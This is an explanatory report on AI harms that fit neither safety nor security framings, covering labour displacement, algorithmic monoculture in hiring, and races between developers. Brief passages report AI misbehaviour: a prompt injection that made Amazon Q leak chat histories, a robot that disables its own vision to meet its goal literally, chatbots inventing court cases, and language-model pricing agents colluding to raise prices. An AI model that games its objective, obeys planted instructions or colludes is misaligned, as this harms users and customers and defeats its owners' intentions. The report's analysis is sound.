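# AI harms that fit neither a safety nor a security framing

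## What "safety" and "security" each cover, and what they leave out

Public policy on artificial intelligence (AI) classes most harms as matters of "safety" or "security". "Safety" covers systems that fail, and "security" covers people who attack a system or use it against others. Some harms involve neither. For example, an accounting firm with forty junior staff who check invoices and draft tax returns might buy an AI model that does this work accurately, then lay off thirty-five of them within a year. The model works as designed, nobody has hacked it, and the partners wanted to lower costs and meant their staff no harm.

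Thirty-five people have lost their income, even though a safety engineer would find nothing to repair in the model and a security team would find no intruder. If enough firms make the same choice, new graduates will struggle to enter the profession. This is structural harm, which incentives, institutions and the combined effect of many uses of AI produce without a system failure or an adversary.

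### Models, alignment, safety and security

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new material such as text and images. Most models today learn to do this from data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. An AI system is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do many kinds of task. A narrow system does only one, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Generality is part of why the accounting firm's purchase matters beyond that firm. A model that drafts tax returns can probably also write advertising copy and answer customers, so employers in several trades may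 face the same choice at about the same time.

Alignment is the tendency of a model or system to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot whose goal is a room free of mess, and which disables its own vision so that it cannot find any. This follows the instruction as worded but isn't what the robot's owner wanted. Whose intentions count depends on the context, and Bengio and colleagues allow for developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The accounting model is aligned with its developer and with the firm. It is harder to say whether it is aligned with society as a whole, because society has no single intention about graduate jobs.

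Older branches of engineering distinguish safety from security by the cause of harm. In aviation, a cracked turbine blade is a safety problem, which airlines address through inspection, maintenance standards and crew procedures, while a passenger with a weapon is a security problem, which airports address by searching bags. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about a system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

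In their example, Alice sends Bob a message, and noise on the line may corrupt it. She can guard against this with a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes and compares. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To guard against her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. The damage may be identical in both cases, but preventing it takes a different tool.

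Other sources distinguish safety from security differently. Bengio and colleagues define the safety of an AI system broadly, to include protection from malicious misuse as well as from malfunctions, and use "security" only for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Qi and colleagues define safety as keeping a system from harming its surroundings, and security as keeping malicious outsiders from harming the system. The broadest definition comes from systems engineering, where *System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, begins by defining safety as freedom from harm. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

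The distinction is also partly an accident of language. Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have one word for both ideas, which caused trouble in nuclear diplomacy. Qi and colleagues report that American officials could often share techniques for preventing accidents, but sharing techniques for stopping attackers risked exposing weaknesses in US defences. The officials therefore had to specify which kind they were offering.

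Safety and security can be distinguished by the cause of a harm. A safety framing attributes the harm to an AI system's failure or unintended behaviour, which should be prevented by fixing or restraining the system. A security framing attributes it to an adversary who attacks, steals or misuses an AI system, and the remedy is to defend against that adversary.

Harm also needs to be distinguished from risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* similarly distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm has occurred, from an AI hazard, in which it could occur. Structural risk is therefore the chance of structural harm. The thirty-five lost jobs are a harm, while the chance that accountancy as a whole stops training beginners is a risk.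 Payroll records can establish the harm, but the risk has to be estimated from forecasts and argument, which are a different and usually weaker kind of evidence.

### Two questions and a grid

Two questions sort cases between the framings. Did a system behave other than intended? Did someone intend harm?

Both definitions depend on what "intend" means. For behaviour, the relevant intentions are the developer's or the user's, as in Bengio and colleagues' definition of a malfunction. For harm, intending means aiming at it. The partners of the accounting firm foresaw that their juniors would lose their jobs, but they did not make the purchase for that purpose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) set a looser test in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, counting any unethical use of AI as misuse, with malicious use as the clearest case. Under that test, a reader who thinks the partners behaved badly could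 classify the firm's conduct as misuse. The stricter test limits "security" to cases in which there is somebody to defend against.

| | Someone intended harm | Nobody intended harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The system behaved other than intended** | Security, often with a safety failure as the result. Hidden instructions make a business chatbot leak a user's conversations. | Safety. A chatbot invents court cases, and lawyers cite them. |
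| **The system behaved as intended** | Security, in the form of misuse. A fraudster uses a voice generator to impersonate someone. | Neither. Demand falls for early-career workers whose tasks a model can do. |

The chatbot in the top left cell is Amazon's Q, a business assistant. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could plant instructions in material the model reads and make it produce a link that, if clicked, would send the user's chat history to the attacker's server. The lawyers in the top right cell relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. Qi and colleagues treat this as an example of overreliance, so part of the fault lay with the lawyers. The voice generator in the bottom left cell has no defect. It produces a convincing voice, as its maker intended, and the criminal uses it to do harm.

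The accounting firm belongs in the bottom right cell, where both answers are no. The real evidence for this kind of harm is more modest than the imagined case. Bengio and colleagues reviewed work published before December 2025 and found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of declining demand for early-career workers in certain exposed occupations, including writing.

Real cases do not always fit in one cell. In 2016 members of the public provoked Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into offensive output. Some people who feed a chatbot hostile input do it only out of curiosity or for fun, so it is not obvious that they intend harm. Causes can also occur in sequence. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car and it then crashes, the takeover is a security breach and the crash is a safety failure. The grid also does not rank harms by severity, so a trivial annoyance and the ruin of an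 industry could both fall in the bottom right cell.

Others have also described harms that fit neither framing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that sorting risks into accidents and misuse leaves out monopolistic markets, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy. They proposed a "structural perspective" to include them, which has since drawn both followers and critics. Bengio and colleagues add "systemic risks" as a third category alongside malicious use and malfunctions. They define these as risks from the way AI changes human behaviour, organisations or society, and include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The EU's AI Act uses the same term differently, for a legal category of large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

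### What depends on the label

The choice of label affects who gets asked for advice. People who worry about misuse consult specialists in other technologies with both civilian and hostile uses, such as biotechnology, while people who worry about accidents consult machine-learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted historians and social scientists consulted too, since many of them study how outcomes that nobody wanted come about.

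Research funding is divided in a similar way. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, funded that research through its own programme. A topic that falls between two such programmes can go unaddressed for a long time. US medical device makers already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration found that it needed separate guidance to make them consider cybersecurity. Congress did not legislate on this until 2022.

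Safety and security also measure failure differently. Engineers who want to reduce accidents usually minimise an expected loss, E[*L*(*x*)], where *x* is an input from ordinary use and *L* is the gap between the intended output and the actual one. Security researchers assume that an opponent chooses *x*, so they try to keep the maximum of *L* low across every input the opponent could pick. A fault that chance would trigger once in a million uses barely moves the average, but an attacker who has found it can trigger it every time, so one successful attack can discredit a defence that performs well on average. The accounting model could do very well on both measures, because *L* covers how far its tax returns depart from correct ones and leaves out how many juniors still have work.

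Much the same happens with official records of things going wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

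Lawful redundancies are not on that list. The OECD's definition of an AI incident is wider. It covers harm from a system's development or use as well as its malfunction, and it adds breaches of labour rights and harm to communities. A town's loss of its main employer might count as harm to communities, but an ordinary firm dismissing junior staff with proper notice probably would not. A fall in hiring spread over ten thousand firms is hard to describe as an event.

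The remedies also differ. The AI Act provides for the recall of a system, which the European Commission's text describes as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. This makes sense for a faulty product. Developers can also retrain a model that misbehaves, and the police can pursue a fraudster. Bengio and colleagues mention different measures for the labour market: monitoring skills to spot occupations at risk, unemployment insurance, reskilling and lifelong learning. None of these changes the model, and a developer could not carry out most of them.

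Liability also depends on a fault or an attack, although the American law here is unsettled. A company that released a model with no guardrails could be liable for the damage that followed. Qi and colleagues suggest that if the company had followed best practice and users deliberately bypassed its guardrails, the attack might break the causal link between the company and the harm. Both arguments concern a guardrail that was missing or bypassed, and the dismissed juniors cannot point to one.

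Some governments have renamed their AI safety institutes too. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy interpreted the change as a narrowing towards harms with a clear perpetrator. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

### Five harms in the remaining cell

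Five kinds of harm can arise without a failure or an adversary, though either can make any of them worse. Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, hiring or wages because AI does tasks that people used to be paid to do. Epistemic degradation is a decline in a society's ability to form, check and share true beliefs, including the loss of skills when people let a model do their thinking. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation that influence depended on. Power concentration is the shift of economic, political or military power to fewer people or organisations. Environmental damage comes from the electricity, water and materials that data centres and their chips consume, whether or not the models work well.

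## The idea of structural risk and the objections to it

So far, this report has defined the harms in the "neither" cell only by the absence of a failure or an adversary. The term "structural" is meant to describe what produces them. In AI policy, it goes back to a 2019 essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Writers have since used it both for a kind of harm and for a kind of cause that can contribute to any harm, including a car crash or a cyberattack, and the two uses lead to different policies.

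### Looking past the last step in the chain

After a disaster, people tend to look at whoever or whatever acted last, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the words "accident" and "misuse" encourage this. Someone who suspects misuse looks for the culprit and asks how to change that person's motives or access to the technology. Someone who suspects an accident looks at the system that misbehaved and wishes its engineer had been more patient, competent or cautious. Both remedies change a single agent's behaviour, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations this would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

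Their historical example is the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among largely defensive states into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. If they did contribute to the war, they were working as designed and nobody was misusing them.

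In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of structural risk, AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, and that situation can also change how people build and use AI.

Nuclear deterrence illustrates how AI could change the situation in which people make decisions. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which means nobody gains by attacking first. Submarines help provide this capability because they are hard to find. If AI made submarines much easier to track by combining sensor data, a state that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no AI systems, yet AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the scenario's plausibility remains to be seen, so it illustrates a mechanism and is not evidence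 that the danger is real. They similarly argue that if AI helps hackers more than defenders, governments have more reason to break into each other's networks first.

The evidence for the other direction is firmer because it comes from an actual event. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering whether to cut the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure to trade safety for performance.

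Armies face the same trade-off. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. An adversary could say the same about the United States.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that analysts ask these questions about an AI technology:

- Does it make defensive actions look like offensive ones, so that it is harder to tell who is aggressive?
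- Does it create abilities that have both peaceful and hostile uses and that spread easily?
- Does it make people less sure of the facts, or more likely to misread each other?
- Does it create new ways to profit at the public's expense, or to gain performance by giving up safety?
- Does it make competition look more like a contest in which the winner takes all?

The answer to all five could be yes for a technology that works perfectly.

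### Galtung and Young on harm without a culprit

Social scientists were writing about harm without a culprit long before 2019. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) wanted to define peace as the absence of violence, and he defined violence as the cause of the difference between what people could achieve, physically and mentally, and what they do achieve. Under this definition, a death from tuberculosis today is violence because the medical resources to prevent it exist, whereas the same death in the eighteenth century was hardly violence because it may have been unavoidable. He rejected the narrower definition of violence, in which an actor deliberately injures or kills someone, because a society could then count as peaceful while its poorest members starved.

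Galtung called violence "personal" when somebody commits it and "structural" when nobody does. In his example, a husband beating his wife is personal violence, while a million husbands keeping a million wives in ignorance is structural violence. He thought ethical systems concerned with intention would catch smaller harms but miss larger ones, though he also warned against attending only to structure.

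Galtung's definition is difficult to apply because someone has to establish what people could have achieved. He admitted that this was highly problematic for mental development, and suggested relying on values that nearly everyone shares, such as literacy. Claims about AI have the same difficulty, since a researcher who says that AI has deprived young accountants of their careers has to estimate what those careers would have been without it. Galtung's concept has also had hostile critics, notably the philosopher C. A. J. Coady in 2008. *Structural Violence* tries to rebut Coady's criticisms one by one.

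The political philosopher Iris Marion Young concentrated on responsibility. Her *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. Sandy can't afford the few flats near her job in a suburban shopping centre, so she spends her savings on a down payment for a car and finds a flat forty-five minutes' drive away. The landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has, and she faces homelessness. Nobody has mistreated her, and one letting agent went out of his way to help. But her situation isn't just bad luck, because a shortage of decent cheap housing is a predictable result of what buyers, lenders, developers and planners normally do.

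Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, defines structural injustice as a situation in which the combined actions of people in institutions put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their capacities, while giving others power or abundant resources. This is narrower than unintended harm because it requires that others benefit.

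Courts usually assign responsibility by what Young calls the liability model, which blames the agent who caused the harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. She uses the clothing trade to show where this model falls short. The American retailer J.C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner who pays too little can say, sometimes truthfully, that a competitor would undercut him if he paid more. If campaigners close his factory, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

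Young therefore adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. She uses this model to question conditions treated as normal under the liability model, without singling out perpetrators. Its purpose is more to prevent future harm than to punish past harm. She argues that people can meet this responsibility only by acting together. She keeps the liability model for those who have done something wrong, such as thugs who beat workers and the managers who hire them.

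One objection to Young is that shared responsibility can make people less willing to blame anyone. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that her model plays down the culpability of the American people for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. A very similar objection came up when AI researchers began using the word "structural".

### Kilian's three classes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structural risk as a perspective to use alongside accident and misuse, but others soon turned it into a category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), for example, lists accident, misuse and structural risks, and cites their essay for the third. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) divides structural risk into three classes, mainly by what comes first in the causal chain.

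In the first class, "antecedent structural causes", an existing social arrangement makes AI more dangerous. Kilian's example is the custom among software developers of publishing their work for anyone to use. If a company publishes a powerful model in full, other people can remove its safety guardrails with a little further training, and the company can't take the model back. The custom has done a great deal of good for software, and Kilian objects only to releasing the most capable general-purpose models without restriction.

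In the second class, "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and changes society. Kilian's example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. These algorithms show users more of what holds their attention, which may gradually make users' preferences more extreme and more predictable, until a society no longer has shared facts. Much of this rests on what Kilian describes as widely believed, which is weaker support than a measured effect.

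The third class is "deleterious feedback loops", in which each side's response makes the original problem worse. For example, China removed barriers between civilian research and its armed forces, which increased American distrust. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to Kilian, the restrictions created a black market in chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own, while the distrust encouraged both governments to take more risks.

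These classes are hard to keep apart. The social media example belongs to the second class, but Kilian also describes it as a feedback loop, and one could put it in the first class by starting with the advertising business that pays for the algorithms. Kilian calls the ordering a chicken-and-egg problem and concedes that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective. Kilian's classes also sort routes to harm, which reveals little about the kind of harm that results. Several of these routes end in misuse or accidents, the two categories that structural risk was supposed to supplement. A published model, for example, might be used by a criminal, which is misuse, or fail inside another country's defence system, which is an accident.

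### Krueger and Shah on "accident"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems. The definition includes nothing about whether anyone saw the harm coming. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that most readers will assume nobody did. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.)

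Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks an existential catastrophe from AI would most likely come from reckless deployment by people who know about the danger. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he writes, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. "Misuse" wrongly suggests that these people mean harm, and he doesn't consider a known side effect an accident. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural in the way that climate change is.

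Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" does not excuse anyone when applied to a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" did sound like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that blame leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, even though their incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

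Part of the disagreement was about what the word "accident" implies. One commenter wrote that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests nobody is at fault. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, answered that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Neither example shows how people understand the word when they read about AI accidents, and nobody in the exchange cited a survey.

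Byrnes and Krueger were closer on the substance. Byrnes wanted to keep a word for AI systems that do what their designers never wanted, but he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. He imagined two countries at war, each with an AI system that fights as its generals intend, and a human population that dies in the crossfire. Krueger said he objected more to treating accident and misuse as the only options than to either word.

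### A kind of harm or a kind of cause

In 2022 Sam Clarke, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jess Whittlestone wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* to clear up the confusion. The post treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so there is no fixed list of structural risks. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would reduce it, but not what proportion of AI risk is structural.

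Clarke still found two overlapping groups of risks useful. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, which Clarke says could also count as an accident. The second is risks that don't look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as the risk of nuclear war if AI makes submarines easier to find.

A reader objected that Uber's engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. Clarke replied that he now found the abstraction mostly unnecessary and confusing. Things can go wrong because of malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of them. One could call a risk "structural" when the cause is mostly incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

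These three plain words fit the Uber case, where engineers made a bad decision under pressure, better than they fit Sandy's. Young's idea of structure includes the results of earlier decisions, such as where planners put the roads and bus routes, as well as the incentives people face now. A graduate who wants to become an accountant after firms have stopped training beginners may have a strong incentive to learn the trade but nowhere to learn it. The word "incentives" covers why the firms stopped hiring, but not the situation that their separate decisions created.

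The discussion under Clarke's post also included a scale of culpability from law:

- intent;
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect;
- recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of it;
- negligence, where the person should have known;
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

The partners in the imaginary accounting firm come closest to oblique intent, even though the redundancies were lawful. The two-question test counts anything short of full intent as "nobody intended harm", so its "neither" cell includes both harms that people knowingly accepted and harms that nobody foresaw.

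For this reason, it is a mistake to define structural harm by the absence of blame. Justin does this in *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, when he describes structural risks as those for which no individual actor or action can be specifically blamed. Under that definition, job losses across an industry would stop being structural if a journalist found a memo in which one executive had predicted them. The two-question test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on blame, so the job losses stay in the "neither" cell whatever the memo said. The Uber crash had structural causes, but it doesn't belong in that cell because it depended on a car failing to stop.

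"Structural" can therefore describe both a kind of cause, present to some degree in most AI risks, and a smaller group of harms that need no other kind of cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) covers both. Its class of "systemic risks" includes concentrated power, and it separately describes "risk amplifiers" that make every class of risk more likely and more severe. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that their categories of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Such overlap matters little in a list of risks, but it would make it senseless to divide a budget among the categories in proportion to their risk.

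If structure is a cause of accidents and attacks, governments should look at incentives even when those are their only concern. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that an AI company could complete all its safety processes and still drift towards failure, because organisational pressures operate through those same processes. The argument draws on three earlier technological disasters, so it is a reason to examine AI companies but not proof that they are drifting. The usual remedy is a rule that binds all competitors. Young notes that governments justify labour standards this way, since decent employers then needn't fear that less scrupulous ones will undercut them.

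Such rules are harder to make between countries, which have no common authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that international rules would need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. They cite two precedents, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from which the United States withdrew in 2002, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

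If structural harm is also a distinct kind of harm, better incentives inside AI companies won't be enough. Somebody has to count the missing junior jobs and have the power to respond, even when every company has behaved responsibly. An agency that studied incentives only after accidents would never investigate those missing jobs, because no accident would have happened. But if a government assigned structural risk only to a separate office, its crash investigators might examine the car's vision system and never ask why the engineers had turned off the brake.

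## How well-behaved, well-secured systems add up to harm

Developers and auditors mostly check AI systems one at a time. A system can pass every check and still contribute to aggregate harm, which is visible only across many systems or uses. Such harm can arise because the systems make the same mistakes, because they react to one another, or because competition pushes their owners into choices they would all rather avoid.

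### Mistakes that coincide

Suppose 100,000 good applicants each apply to the same five employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of them, for a total of 50,000 wrongful rejections. If the five systems err independently, about 41,000 people are wrongly rejected at least once, but only about one is rejected by all five employers (100,000 × 0.1⁵). If the employers all use the same model, it rejects the same 10,000 people every time, so all 10,000 are shut out of all five jobs.

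An auditor who visited any one of these employers would find a 10% error rate in both cases. To see the difference, the auditor would have to compare the employers' lists of rejected applicants.

When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, their errors coincide. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting every field with the same variety, which can let one disease destroy the whole crop. Monoculture can also make AI-written text more alike. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) includes it among four levels at which AI can create systemic risk.

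Monoculture can also hurt employers, even without any unusual event. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm can use either its own recruiter, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there are cases in which each firm makes better hires with the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires if both used recruiters.

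In a small invented example, two firms each gain by switching from recruiters to the same algorithm, yet both end up worse off. Two strong applicants are worth 10 each to either firm, and a weak one is worth nothing. The algorithm ranks a strong applicant first 90% of the time, and recruiters do so 80% of the time. After putting a strong applicant first, both put the weak one second half the time. If both firms use recruiters, the average hire is worth 7.40. A firm that switches to the algorithm alone gets 8.20, while its competitor gets 7.20. If the competitor then switches too, both get 7.25, and neither would gain by switching back alone. They do worse than at the start because a firm whose first choice has already been hired must take the runner-up from the same list, whereas a second recruiter would have given an independent opinion.

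The loss here is only 2%. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not Jon, the 2021 author), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) put a bound on how large it could get. They prove that the best achievable total value is at most twice what firms get when none can gain by switching alone. They find this reassuring, but the bound still allows firms to lose half the possible value, and it counts only value to employers. It also assumes that each ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. A model with a strong bias against some group could break that assumption, and the loss could then be larger.

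Even if employers buy models from different companies, those models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. For another 349 models, on a different set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

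Newer models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs for which the right choice was known. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. By the paper's formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

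If two of the five employers had models with this correlation, about 6% of good applicants would get rejections from both, compared with 1% if the models' errors were independent and 10% if the employers shared a model. These figures are only a rough guide, because judging responses is a different task from judging applicants.

Choosing models that work differently somewhat reduces how often they make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models generate text from how well a compression program could shrink their outputs together. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. Agreement on wrong answers, measured so that 0 is chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different.

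Some reported correlations exaggerate the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events that had already been decided. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also found no sign that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

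In one of two experiments that tested hiring directly, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 real résumés, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not all of the rejections were necessarily mistakes.

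In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from ten companies which of two invented candidates to interview for each of 760 invented job vacancies. They varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and asked each model 20 times. They tested each model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. At least nine of the ten models usually rejected the same candidate in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

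Most of this increase came about because post-trained models gave more weight to skills and experience, as employers want, and so agreed more often about which candidate was better. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older candidates. After post-training, the models shut out 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones. The study used short synthetic profiles and fairly small models, so real hiring may differ.

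Applicants can also gain from monoculture. When Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm hired one person, successful applicants got employers they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose between them. If the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture mostly affects who goes without a job rather than how many people do.

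### Pricing software that learns not to compete

Systems that make no mistakes can still harm people by reacting to each other. Suppose two shops use software to set the price of the same product. If both charge a high price, they share a profit of 10 a week. A shop that undercuts the other earns 9 that week, but the other then cuts its price too, and from then on they share only 2 a week.

Let *δ* be the weight a shop gives to next week's profit relative to this week's. Keeping the price high is worth 5/(1 − *δ*) to each shop, and undercutting is worth 9 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the price high is therefore at least as profitable when *δ* is 0.5 or more. With five shops the threshold rises to about 0.81, because each shop has a smaller share of the high profits to protect. Executives who agreed to keep prices high would be running a cartel, but the calculation is the same without an agreement.

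Software can learn by itself to charge more than the competitive price. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts, Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Q-learning algorithms in simulated markets. These algorithms learn by trial and error which action earns the highest reward in each situation.

Language models do the same, and quickly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. Prices and profits rose above competitive levels although nobody had told the models to collude, partly because the models avoided starting price wars. Seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions greatly affected how high prices went. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the products up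 between them.

This behaviour may not survive in a more varied market. In the simulations of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents with a high *δ* raised prices by 22% when there were two of them, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The rise from two to three agents doesn't fit the calculation above, but the later fall does. Agents with a low *δ* priced competitively. When language models faced Q-learning algorithms, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 rounds. The mixture of algorithms protected customers, much as it would protect applicants in the hiring example.

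A shop owner who instructs software to collude is misusing it. If the owner only asks for the highest profit, and the software earns it by not competing, the software has worked as intended and nobody has attacked it. The findings about phrasing make these cases harder to tell apart, because an owner could learn which harmless-looking instruction leads to higher prices.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three kinds of failure that can occur when AI agents interact: collusion, miscoordination and conflict. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as two self-driving cars might if they followed different rules about who gives way. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though they would all gain from it.

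### Races between developers

AI developers can face a similar conflict. Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model and can either test it for six more months or release it now. The table gives their expected profits in invented units, after subtracting what they would have to pay for any faults.

| | B tests for longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for longer** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
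| **A releases now** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

A earns more by releasing than by testing, whether B tests (4 rather than 3) or releases (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both release and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested. The hiring firms that switched to the shared algorithm were in the same position.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes this pressure to release systems before adequate testing, and adds that coordination failures can prevent action even when everyone agrees on the problem. The pressure on Uber's engineers to turn off the emergency brake was similar. But the numbers in the table are assumptions, and outsiders don't know the companies' real payoffs. If a faulty release damaged a developer's reputation so much that releasing alone earned only 2.5, each developer would prefer to test as long as it expected the other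 to test. They would then need only a way to reassure each other, such as outside inspectors.

With the original numbers, the developers need something stronger. A fine of 2 for early release would reduce the profit from releasing alone to 2 and the profit from releasing together to 0. Testing would then be the better choice whatever the other developer did, so both would earn 3 and neither would pay the fine. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a rule that restricts its own releases.

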